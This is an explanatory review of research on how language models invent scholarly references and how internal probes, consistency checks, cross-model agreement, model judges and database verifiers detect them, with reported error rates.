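Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, suggests that components promoting a "can't answer" reply are active by default when a user asks a question, and that a familiar name activates other components that suppress them, so the model answers. Haiku could say which sport Michael Jordan plays but declined to say for Michael Batkin, an unknown name. The model may invent an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model doesn't have the fact.

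This happened when researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The familiarity components were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline, and activating them for Batson made it give a false answer.

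The evidence is limited to a few prompts in one model, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. One intervention, activating the "unknown name" components, did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

Haiku's false answer was a corrupted reference rather than an invented one, but the same sequence might help explain why models so rarely decline to give references on thinly covered subjects. For example, if a model has often seen body dysmorphic disorder mentioned, the name could switch off the refusal when a user asks for papers on the condition, even though the model remembers few of them.

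Many models, however, have no refusal to switch off. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on Polish people and places. In Gemma-4-12B, shifting the model's internal activity towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and made-up athletes from 73% to zero. Shifting it the other way raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Each group had only 42 names. The largest models of the three other families (Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3) also carried a signal that separated real names from made-up ones, but nothing turned that signal into a refusal, and none of them declined once in 1,600 answers.

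Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found nearly the opposite order of events in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A model gives each possible first token a score. The researchers took the highest score for a token that would begin a normal answer and subtracted the highest score for a token that would begin an admission of ignorance. A positive result means the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time.

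This margin is a sum of contributions from the network's parts, so the push in each direction could be traced to particular parts. The push to answer built up through the earlier layers. The push to abstain came mainly in the last fifth of the network and was often too weak, so the margin stayed positive for 27% of unanswerable questions. Tenfold amplification of the parts that push toward answering nearly eliminated needless refusals, but even thousandfold amplification of the parts that push toward abstaining did not eliminate unsupported answers.

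In Haiku, by contrast, refusal is the default, and a familiar name suppresses it. Both accounts may be correct for the models they describe, since developers train models to decline in different ways. The studies also used different questions, and many of Nguyen and colleagues' were unanswerable because a necessary passage was missing, not because they contained an unknown name.

### Before the reference or after it

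A signal that appears before the model starts writing could trigger a refusal or a search, while a later one can only flag the result or prompt a second attempt. Chen and colleagues ask whether an error is already determined before the model writes anything, but their probes cannot answer this because they were applied to finished references. The hidden state for a false surname already includes that surname. In a live system, such a probe could score each token just after the model chose it and stop a false author list partway through, but it could not give a warning before the first wrong token. The CETT scores are averages over a whole field, so they would be complete only once the model had finished the field.

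The other studies include measurements from before the answer, but they predict different things.

| Study | When it reads the activity | What it predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | After the reference is finished | A wrong field | 0.81–0.92 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Before the answer | A wrong answer | 0.73 |
| Brzezinka | Before the answer | A made-up name in the question | 0.86–0.93 |
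| Nguyen and colleagues | Before the answer | An unanswerable question | 0.86 on average |

The highest scores measured before the model answers are for detecting properties of the question. Spelling may account for some of Brzezinka's result, since a classifier given only the letters of each name reached 0.79. More importantly, a request for papers on a real topic usually contains no made-up name and does have an answer. Most invented references are wrong answers to answerable questions, which Nguyen and colleagues exclude. The result from Ferrando and colleagues is the closest match to this case, and it has the lowest AUC in the table.

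Errors that draw on real knowledge of a subject may be especially hard to catch this way. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes these knowledge-based errors from errors with no such basis, and argues that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Models trained on 1,000 examples of errors without that basis refused only 28% of the questions that led to knowledge-based errors. Models trained on 1,000 examples of knowledge-based errors refused only 33%. The "RFM and CLV" reference looks like a knowledge-based error.

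## Detecting invented references without looking them up

Probes use a model's internal activity, which most users of commercial chatbots cannot access. Other methods use only text. They involve questioning a model repeatedly, comparing the output of several models or runs, analysing the wording of a reference, or asking a model whether the reference is real.

### Asking who wrote it

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed an idea from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. The researchers gave a model a title and asked it in three separate sessions who wrote the work. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and scored the overlap in names from 0 to 100%. If the model has memorized who wrote the work, the same names should recur. If the title is invented,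 the model has no memorized names to repeat, so the names tend to change.

In one session, the model attributed "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to Mark Braverman and three co-authors, and in another to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. The two lists had no names in common, yet when asked directly whether the paper existed, the model said yes.

The test used six models of the time, including GPT-4. Each model gave five titles for each of 200 computer science topics, and a title counted as real if Bing found the exact phrase. Of GPT-4's 1,000 titles, 46.8% were invented. The author question separated these from the real ones with an AUC of 0.878. The best direct question, which asked ten times whether the work existed and counted the yeses, reached 0.887, and combining the two methods worked better still. The author question had a clear advantage with ChatGPT and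 the largest Llama 2 model. Neither method worked well on the smaller Llama models.

Asking a model several times who wrote a reference fails to expose an invention when the title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Hillier and Lieberman all three times, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a later method, SAC3, which rephrases the question and also puts it to other models. That should catch some errors that one model repeats, but a second model might well name Hillier and Lieberman too.

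The opposite mistake, flagging a real work as invented because the model can't name its authors, is probably more common than this test suggests. The model had produced all the real titles in the test itself, so it could probably name their authors reliably. Models often give the wrong authors for less-cited works, and their answers about these may vary as much as their answers about invented ones.

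Agrawal and colleagues call their methods only partly reliable and impractically expensive. Running all the checks on GPT-4's titles cost about $74, or seven cents a title, while a Bing search cost 2.5 cents. They were more interested in what the checks reveal about models, and concluded that a model may contain enough information to identify a reference it has just invented.

### Keeping the references that recur

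Real references also recur more often when a model answers the same request again. Xu and colleagues measured this as

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of references).

If 100 references contain 42 different titles, the stability is 0.58. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invented ones, both the highest of the thirteen models. GPT-5 had a wider gap, averaging 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invented ones.

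The score understates how stable the valid references are, because it cannot reach 1. Xu and colleagues repeated each request 4, 6 or 12 times, depending on the length of the list, so a model that gave identical lists every time would score only 0.75, 0.83 or 0.92. But a stability of 0.23 means some invented titles recurred too, so repetition does not prove that a work exists.

Naser based two filters on the same pattern. The first keeps a reference if several models generate it, and the second keeps one if a single model generates it in at least two of three runs.

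| How often the title appeared | Share that matched a real record |
|---|---|
| Named by one model | 16.5% |
| Named by two models | 87.4% |
| Named by three or more models | 95.6% |
| Named in one of three runs | 28.6% |
| Named in two or three runs | 88.9% |

These figures may overstate how well the filters work on references written from memory. If the analysis included the prompts that gave every model the same list of candidate papers, models could have cited the same real papers by copying them from the list. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had by far the greatest overlap in titles, at 0.54, while most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25. Naser suggests that shared training is the reason, but these two models also wrote few references beyond the number that the lists would account for.

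The 16.5% figure is probably too low as well. If a model drops a subtitle, it produces a title that no other model has given, and the shortened title may also fail Naser's strict matching rule.

Agreement between models is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested three models on maths tutoring dialogues and found that they agreed more with one another (0.76 to 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) than with human experts (0.52 to 0.60). Using several models still seems to help more than running one model repeatedly. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), which had models assess scientific papers, five runs of one model agreed with reviewers 89.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among five different models.

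Models could share a mistaken reference that is common in their training data. Elsevier's made-up sample article, for example, might pass a consensus filter.

### What the filters throw away

Both filters favour famous works. Suppose ten models each independently have a 50% chance of naming a famous paper and a 5% chance of naming an obscure one.

| | Famous paper | Obscure paper |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model names it | 99.9% | 40% |
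| At least three models name it | 95% | 1% |

The filter hardly affects the chance of finding a famous paper, but it almost eliminates the chance of finding an obscure one. Models tend to cite well-known works even before filtering. In Naser's study, the real references had median citation counts between 359 and about 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields.

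Someone entering a new field may want the famous works, but a specialist probably has them already and is looking for less famous ones. For the specialist, a reference that only one model names is worth looking up before discarding.

### Clues in the wording

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the reference itself, based on 27 features such as the length of the title, the number of authors, the year and the presence of a DOI. The invented references listed fewer authors on average than real ones (1.81 against 2.07), used "et al." less often (5% against 22%) and were dated about a year later. The best single feature reached an AUC of only 0.62, but the classifier reached 0.876 by combining them. When Naser tested it on references from a model excluded from its training data, the AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5.

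A list of 10 invented and 30 real references contains 300 pairs of one invented and one real reference. An AUC of 0.834 means that the classifier ranks about 250 of these pairs correctly. How many real references it flags depends on the threshold and on how the scores are spread. The table uses a threshold that catches 8 of the 10 invented references, and assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

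| Case | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly | Real references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, unseen | 0.916 | 25 of 300 | 4 of 30 | 67% |
| Models seen in training | 0.876 | 37 of 300 | 6 of 30 | 56% |
| Unseen models, average | 0.834 | 50 of 300 | 9 of 30 | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5, unseen | 0.672 | 98 of 300 | 18 of 30 | 31% |

With average detection performance for unseen models, a reader would look up 17 of 40 references instead of all of them, and would miss two invented ones. If only one of the 40 were invented, six or seven real references would, on average, look more suspicious than the invented one.

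Even these results may be optimistic. Most of the references that Naser labelled hallucinated were probably real, and the labels depended partly on each reference's authors and year, which the classifier also uses. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to predict the matching score, and its AUC for detecting references that don't exist could be quite different.

### Asking a model for a verdict

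Xu and colleagues gave each of their thirteen models 100 references from published papers, one at a time, and asked whether each was real. Half the references were valid, and the models had online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average. The best, ERNIE 4.5, scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Claude Sonnet 4 came last with 27%.

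Guessing would not normally give such a low average. Half of the references were valid, so random guessing would score about 50%, and rejecting everything would score exactly 50%. But the models rejected 70% of the valid references and only 46% of the invalid ones, so reversing every verdict would have raised the average to 62%.

The choice of references could explain this. They came from the team's audit of published papers, where more than half of the references that the program flagged were real. If the valid test items came from this group, a program with web search had already failed to find them, and a model would be unlikely to recognise them. Some invalid references closely resembled famous papers. One listed AugMix, a well-known method for making image classifiers more robust, under the title "A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift" instead of "A Simple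 Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". A model that remembers the real paper could easily accept the false title.

The scoring probably lowered the models' results further. The audit's program had matched references by title alone, but the prompt asked the models whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate. A model that rejected a reference to a real paper because the year was wrong would have followed the prompt but been marked incorrect.

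Search may not have worked properly either, because Xu and colleagues turned it on through a third-party service, which they warn may not have activated each developer's own tools. But even without search, a model should do no worse than chance unless the references themselves are misleading. Unreadable replies are also an unlikely cause, because Claude Sonnet 4 followed the required format every time in the main experiment.

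Newer tests confirm that the results depend heavily on which references are used. *CiteAudit* tested models on clean database records, some deliberately altered, and on references from real manuscripts.

| Model and test set | Faulty references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, database records | 91% | 0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.2, manuscripts | 78% | 48% | 55.9% |
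| Claude Sonnet 4.5, database records | 99% | 94% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, manuscripts | 75% | 26% | 74.0% |

GPT-5.2 did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the database records and much worse on the manuscripts, so results on one set would not have predicted results on the other. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a checker when few references are faulty, because a checker that passed every manuscript reference would have scored 86%, more than either model. When the team tried models through their web interfaces, the models did not reliably search even when told to.

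*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve models without search. Most of the references were to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023, and most of the faulty ones were altered versions of real records. Every model flagged a larger share of the faulty references than of the sound ones, so models do not typically score below chance as judges. The last two columns below convert the results for five of the models into precision when 2% or 40% of references are faulty. Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for conference papers, while 40% is closer to what many models produce from memory.

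| Model | Faulty references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged | Precision at 2% | Precision at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 46% |

The better models could therefore help someone check a list of references that a chatbot wrote from memory. If they were used on a conference paper, though, most of the references they flagged would be real.

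These rates vary with the prompt's wording and over time. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although it hardly changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.7, accessed through the same outside service both times, wrongly flagged 7.2% of sound references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

Most of the models also rejected real papers that were too recent to be in their training data. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did about as well on these papers as on older ones, but their training data was the most recent of the twelve models' and may have included them. Giving the models their cutoff date reduced false positives, mostly by making them decline to give a verdict.

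Almost every model had the most trouble detecting titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, and author lists swapped between papers. In a small pilot for *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Gemini caught nine of ten invented references, missing one whose title was very similar to that of a real publication.

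## Looking references up: how automated verifiers work and how often they err

A model that judges a reference from memory can compare it only with what it learned in training. A verifier searches bibliographic databases for the work and compares the reference with the record it finds. Verifiers catch most wholly invented works this way, but they are less reliable on corrupted references, and many also flag a large share of genuine ones.

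### From a PDF to a verdict

CiteVerifier, the program that Xu and colleagues used both to test thirteen models and to audit published papers, follows the usual steps. In the audit it started from PDFs, which record where characters sit on a page but not which of them form a title. A program called GROBID splits the reference list into entries and labels the authors, title, venue and year in each. CiteVerifier then searches for the title in this order, stopping when it finds a match:

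1. its own store of references it has already checked
2. a local copy of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and then Google Scholar
3. the open web, which may have technical reports and papers too new for the databases
4. the same places again, after a language model has reread the raw text in case GROBID misread it.

Other verifiers query Crossref, where most scholarly publishers register their DOIs, or the free catalogues OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

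A search can return several candidates, so the program has to score how well each one fits. CiteVerifier compares only the titles, using edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. It divides that number by the length of the title and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity score. If the best candidate scores above 0.9, CiteVerifier counts the reference as valid. A title of 100 characters can therefore differ in nine of them and still pass, which is enough to change a word or two.

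Xu and colleagues support this threshold by reporting that only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or below, compared with 50.3% of model-written ones. The 0.4% is good evidence that the rule seldom flags published references. The 50.3% is less useful because it is just the failure rate from applying the threshold in the test of thirteen models. Scores for model-written references also rise gradually, with no obvious gap at 0.9, so a different threshold would have given a different rate. The hand checks are better support because they almost always agreed with the program.

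It is harder to know how many invalid references CiteVerifier misses. In the audit, the team checked 400 references that had passed and found no invalid ones, but that result is compatible with up to about 0.75% of passed references being invalid. At that rate, CiteVerifier would have missed about 16,500 invalid references among 2.2 million, more than twenty times the 739 that the team confirmed.

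### Two references under three rules

CiteVerifier checks only the title, so it gives a perfect score to a reference with a real title and the right venue but the wrong authors and year. Naser's rule gives the title only 60 of its 100 points. The same reference therefore scores 60 and counts as invented, because it falls below both of Naser's thresholds, 80 and 65.

In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a third rule. They tested the reference checker on the scientific AI web platform AtomGPT. The checker searches Semantic Scholar for the closest papers and scores the match, giving the title 60% of the weight, the authors 25% and the journal 15%. It ignores the year. A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 "partial" and anything lower "likely hallucinated". The reference with the wrong authors and year scores 75, so it is labelled "partial".

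A small error in the title can reverse the verdicts. If a reference to "Attention Is All You Need" is correct except that its title ends in "Want", four of the 25 characters differ, so the similarity is 0.84 and CiteVerifier rejects it. Naser's rule compares words instead. The two titles share four of their six distinct words, which gives 40 points, and the matching authors and year add 40 more, for a total of 80.

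| Rule | Real title and venue, wrong authors and year | One wrong word in a short title, the rest correct |
|---|---|---|
| CiteVerifier | 1.00, valid | 0.84, invalid |
| Naser | 60, invented | 80, genuine |
| AtomGPT | 75, partial | 80 to 90, verified |

The range in the last cell allows for different ways of measuring title similarity.

How much this matters depends on which faults are common. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) re-examined 423 faulty references from the *CiteAudit* test set, all originally found in real manuscripts, and traced 252 of them to a real work. Of these, 185 had only the authors wrong and 15 only the publication details, such as the venue or year. A check of titles alone would pass those 200 references, or 47% of the faulty ones. Xu and colleagues accept this because they wanted to find works that do not exist, but an editor who wants a correct bibliography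 would also need to check the authors and publication details.

AtomGPT's rule also substitutes the title's score for the author or journal score when a reference lacks that field or the parser fails to extract it. The title of a real paper, with nothing else, therefore scores 100, and deleting a false author list can change a reference's rating from "partial" to "verified".

### When every test item is fake

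Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT checker on the 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025 that Ansari had classified. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. They report that it caught 94%, a figure that counts every "partial" as a catch.

The 28 partial references averaged 93.6 out of 100 for title but 8.1 for authors, so most of them probably pair a real or nearly real title with the wrong authors. A check of titles alone would have accepted most of them. Journal names helped little. The checker could extract one from only 44 of the 100 references, and the six references it wrongly verified had lower average journal scores than the ones it flagged. Those six closely resembled real papers, averaging 98.8 for title and 60.4 for authors.

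The test contained no genuine references, so it cannot measure precision. A program that flagged everything would have caught 100%. The test can also count a malfunction as a success, because the checker gives a score of zero when Semantic Scholar limits requests or returns nothing. On a genuine reference, that score would be a false positive. The choice of references may also have raised the detection rate. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found all 100 with an automated checker before its staff confirmed them, so the set leaves out any inventions that its checker missed.

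### Fourteen kinds of fault

Kim and colleagues measured both kinds of error with HALLMARK, which has 1,036 correct records and 1,490 faulty ones. They gave each tool the records in BibTeX, a format with labelled fields, so the results do not include errors from reading PDFs.

The table compares two tools, GPT-5.1 without search and bibtex-updater, on all 14 types of fault. Bibtex-updater searches Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar, picks the best match by title and authors, and then compares the remaining fields. Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound.

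| Fault | Does the work exist? | Caught by bibtex-updater | Caught by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI leads nowhere | Usually | 100% | 100% |
| Venue does not exist | Yes | 44% | 100% |
| Placeholder authors, such as "John Doe" | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Year in the future | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Another paper's authors | Yes | 99% | 45% |
| Title changed by a word or two | Yes | 88% | 58% |
| Wrong venue | Yes | 45% | 85% |
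| Preprint cited as a published paper | Yes | 68% | 74% |
| Authors missing from the list | Yes | 22% | – |
| Preprint with the wrong venue and year | Yes | 61% | – |
| Real authors, invented title | No | 100% | 89% |
| Real DOI, invented title and authors | No | 100% | 100% |
| Everything invented | No | 100% | 93% |
| Details of two or three papers merged | In part | 100% | – |

Most types have only 26 to 78 examples, so only the large gaps mean much. Looking references up helps most with altered titles and swapped authors, which a model can recognise only if it knows the real title or authors exactly. It helps least with venues, partly because databases do not always distinguish a preprint from the published paper. When bibtex-updater cannot confirm a record, the scoring counts it as passed, which also lowers these rates.

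Combining the two tools is not straightforward, even though they look complementary. Kim and colleagues put bibtex-updater's findings into GPT-5.1's prompt and told the model to use its own judgement too. The prompt usually contained the right answer, but the model caught only 48% of swapped author lists, compared with 45% on its own. It apparently treated many of the mismatches as database errors.

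### More searching, more false positives

Giving a model direct access to databases raised its recall but did not make its flags more reliable. The precision column below is again based on an assumed 2% rate of faulty references.

| Configuration | Faulty records caught | Sound records wrongly flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
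| GPT-5.1 searching Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, free to call bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, free to call bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater's findings in the prompt | 84.3% | 14.4% | 11% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 for unresolved records | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

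Sonnet 4.6 had wrongly flagged only 12.7% of sound records when working from memory at around the same time, so access to the tool more than tripled its false-positive rate. Kim and colleagues think the models tend to flag a record as soon as one database has no match, although no database is complete.

They tested this explanation without a language model. A simple program searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title and applied three rules to the same results.

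| Rule | Faulty records caught | Sound records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

For nearly three quarters of the sound records, the program found no match in at least one database. Flagging a record only when none of the three databases has a match removes most false positives, but it also misses most faults, because many faulty records carry the title of a real paper. A verifier therefore needs to check both whether the work is absent from every database and whether any entry it finds contradicts the reference.

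The best result in the larger table comes from a two-stage system, but the second stage added very little. On this set of 1,119 records, bibtex-updater settled 882 and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five searches for each. Sonnet labelled 151 faulty and 2 sound, and left 84 undecided, which the scoring counted as faulty. Flagging all 237 without running Sonnet would have changed the outcome for only two records.

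That shortcut works here because the databases cover machine-learning conferences well, so a record that bibtex-updater can't confirm is nearly always faulty. It would fail in biomedicine, where bibtex-updater could not confirm 71% of 152 sound records. Sonnet's searches did matter there, since the two-stage system reached a verdict on all 152 and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

### Changing the definition changes the winner

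Four of HALLMARK's fault types are errors in references to real works: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as published, an incomplete author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. Someone looking for invented references may not want a tool to flag these. Kim and colleagues therefore scored 20 tool configurations in three ways on a second set of 831 records. The four types made up 27% of the faulty records in that set. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines hits, misses and false positives into one number. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for guessing.

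| Configuration | All 14 types are faults | The four types left out | The four types count as sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |
| DOI lookup only | 0.211 | 0.273 | 0.274 |

Leaving out the four types changed the rank of 12 configurations. Counting them as sound changed the rank of 16 and put bibtex-updater first. The two-stage system lost its lead because it flags 99.3% of records with these faults, while bibtex-updater alone flags 59.7%.

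Even this comparison does not isolate invented references. The benchmark produces at least six of the other ten types mainly by changing one field of a real record, such as the DOI or the year, so those are corrupted references too, although Kim and colleagues describe all ten as works that do not exist. A ranking based only on nonexistent works would use three or four of the 14 types and could differ again. The conferences that screen submissions have not agreed on a definition either.

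Deciding which records were faulty was also hard. When the team checked HALLMARK's labels against live databases, it found that it had marked 52 real papers as hallucinated. bibtex-updater had already classified 40 of them as valid.

### References that ChatGPT wrote

Most of HALLMARK's faults are artificial, so Kim and colleagues also tried several tools on references from the study by Walters and Wilder, who had checked ChatGPT's output by hand. The tool bibtex-updater caught 92.9% of the 169 faulty references and flagged 7.6% of the 172 sound ones. It found all 139 invented works but only 3 of the 12 real works listed with the wrong authors. On HALLMARK's main records it had caught 99% of swapped author lists, but each of those lists was copied whole from another paper. ChatGPT may get some of the names right, which makes the error harder to spot.

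GPT-5.1 with access to bibtex-updater did better still, catching 97.5% and wrongly flagging 4.5% of the sound references, compared with 47.0% of the sound machine-learning records. Kim and colleagues explain that the sound references in the ChatGPT set are journal articles that databases index well, so the model seldom had to interpret a partial match. They had removed books, chapters and websites, about 32% of the original references, because database tools cannot resolve them, so the 4.5% rate excludes some of the hardest references to check.

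### Results on real manuscripts

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on three scholarly documents with 104 references. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 faulty, counting wrong details as well as unverifiable works.

| Tool | Faulty references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
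| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 47% |

HalRef's precision was the same as if it had flagged references at random, since 32% of them were faulty. It may have been at a disadvantage because it expects either a bibliography file or PDFs in the format of one group of language-processing conferences. HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of three databases: DBLP, arXiv and the ACL Anthology, which holds language-processing papers. It wrongly flagged the fewest references but missed the largest number of faulty ones.

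These tools wrongly flagged between 28% and 75% of sound references, far more than bibtex-updater did on HALLMARK. One likely reason is that several had to extract references from PDFs, while HALLMARK supplies clean records. The sample is small, though, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. If RefChecker's rates held in a paper where 2% of references were faulty, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

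The *CiteAudit* test set is much larger, with 3,356 references from real manuscripts, of which 467 are faulty. Its creators also built a verifier of the same name, which combines database lookups, web search and a language model's judgement. Tong and colleagues reran the verifier with two other models and compared it with their own system, CiteAnchor. The *CiteAudit* team published the results in the first two rows.

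| Verifier and model | Faulty references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% | 19.9% |
| CiteAudit, Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 5.2% | 74.9% |
| CiteAudit, GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.3% | 4.2% | 75.1% |
| CiteAnchor, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.9% | 1.9% | 87.5% |
| CiteAudit, OpenResearcher-30B | 47.5% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| CiteAnchor, OpenResearcher-30B | 82.2% | 4.4% | 75.0% |

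CiteAnchor clearly beats CiteAudit when both use the same model, though the reruns kept CiteAudit's original prompts, which may suit the new models less well. Compared with CiteAudit's published result, CiteAnchor has fewer false positives (54 instead of 149) but misses more faults (89 instead of 23). This trade-off is better for screening papers in which 2% of references are faulty, because about 47% of CiteAnchor's flags would be correct, compared with 27% for the published version of CiteAudit.

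CiteAnchor first works out whether a reference is to a paper, a book or a web resource, because each type needs different databases and checks. It follows any identifiers, searches the databases that suit that type, and searches Google only if they return no plausible match. For every field, it distinguishes agreement, contradiction and missing information. A database record without a page number, for example, neither confirms nor contradicts the page number in the reference. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, and a language model judges the rest. CiteAnchor also tries to name the real source behind a faulty reference.

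The order of these checks matters as much as the search. When Tong and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same retrieved records but asked for a single overall verdict, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.841 to 0.643. Removing Google and Google Scholar from the search lowered it less, to 0.734.

### Where false positives come from

Some errors begin before the search. If the parser joins a title to the journal name or drops half of it, a genuine reference may match nothing. The audit by Xu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common this is. If 0.4% of its 2.2 million references scored 0.9 or below, that is about 8,800, but only 2,530 remained after the team filtered out extraction errors. Garbled text would then have caused around 70% of the low scores. Parsing with a language model can repair some of this text, but the results vary more, and the AtomGPT checker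 sometimes gives the same reference a different verdict on a second run.

A genuine work can also be absent from the databases, or the program can fail to find it there. Naser used a model with web search to check 75 references that had scored below 65, the lower of the two thresholds, and it found that eight were real. Technical failures can also make a real paper seem to be missing. While Kim and colleagues were comparing rules for combining databases, Semantic Scholar rejected their access key on every request, so they had to leave that database out. A verifier that treats such an error as "no record found" will flag real papers whenever a database is unavailable.

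Many works can be correctly cited in more than one way. A paper may appear as a preprint one year and in a journal the next, with a new venue and sometimes a changed author list. Journals may also give separate dates for online and print publication. On a set of records from biomedicine and from computer science outside machine learning, bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 37.5% of the correct records, partly because the biomedical ones had conflicting dates, initials in place of authors' full names, and different labels for preprints. Kim and colleagues then built a cleaner set of older biomedical papers, using Crossref's details for each DOI, and bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 11.2%. Even an ordinary abbreviation, such as "ACM Trans. Graph.", could trigger a flag.

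A verifier can avoid these errors by ignoring years and venues, as CiteVerifier does, but then it cannot catch a wrong year or venue. CiteAnchor instead groups the versions of a work and accepts normal differences between them.

Verifiers also err on books and websites, because scholarly databases cover them poorly. Of the 1,791 false positives in the audit by Xu and colleagues, 490 were references to blogs, code repositories and other non-academic sources. There is little evidence on how well newer verifiers handle such sources, since only four of the 423 faulty references that Tong and colleagues annotated were to books.

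Even less is known about works in other languages. HALLMARK's main records are all in English. Kim and colleagues point out that accents, name order and the spelling of Asian names in the Latin alphabet can make a correct reference differ from its record, but they did not measure how often this causes a false positive.

### How faulty references get through

A verifier can accept an invented reference that resembles a real paper because it treats the differences as harmless. One reference in the *CiteAudit* set gives the real title "ATOM3D: Tasks on Molecules in Three Dimensions" but lists ten authors, seven of whom had no part in the paper. CiteAudit's verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted it and attributed the mismatch to shortened or differing records. Mismatches often do have that cause, so a rule strict enough to reject this reference will also reject some genuine ones.

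Other faulty references pass because they appear in Google Scholar, which creates entries even for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found such an entry for an article on detecting hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a computer chip. Several papers cite the article, but it is not in the journal's archive, and its volume and page numbers do not fit the year given. Xu and colleagues suspect it might be an internal or restricted document. A verifier that accepts any Google Scholar entry as proof would pass this reference whether or not the article exists.

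Web search has the same weakness. Another reference in the *CiteAudit* set cites "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", attributed to Chen Zhu and others, with an arXiv number that belongs to a different paper. Tong and colleagues found no bibliographic record of the survey, but CiteAudit's verifier accepted the reference because a web page repeated the title and author names.

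## What screening finds in published papers and court filings

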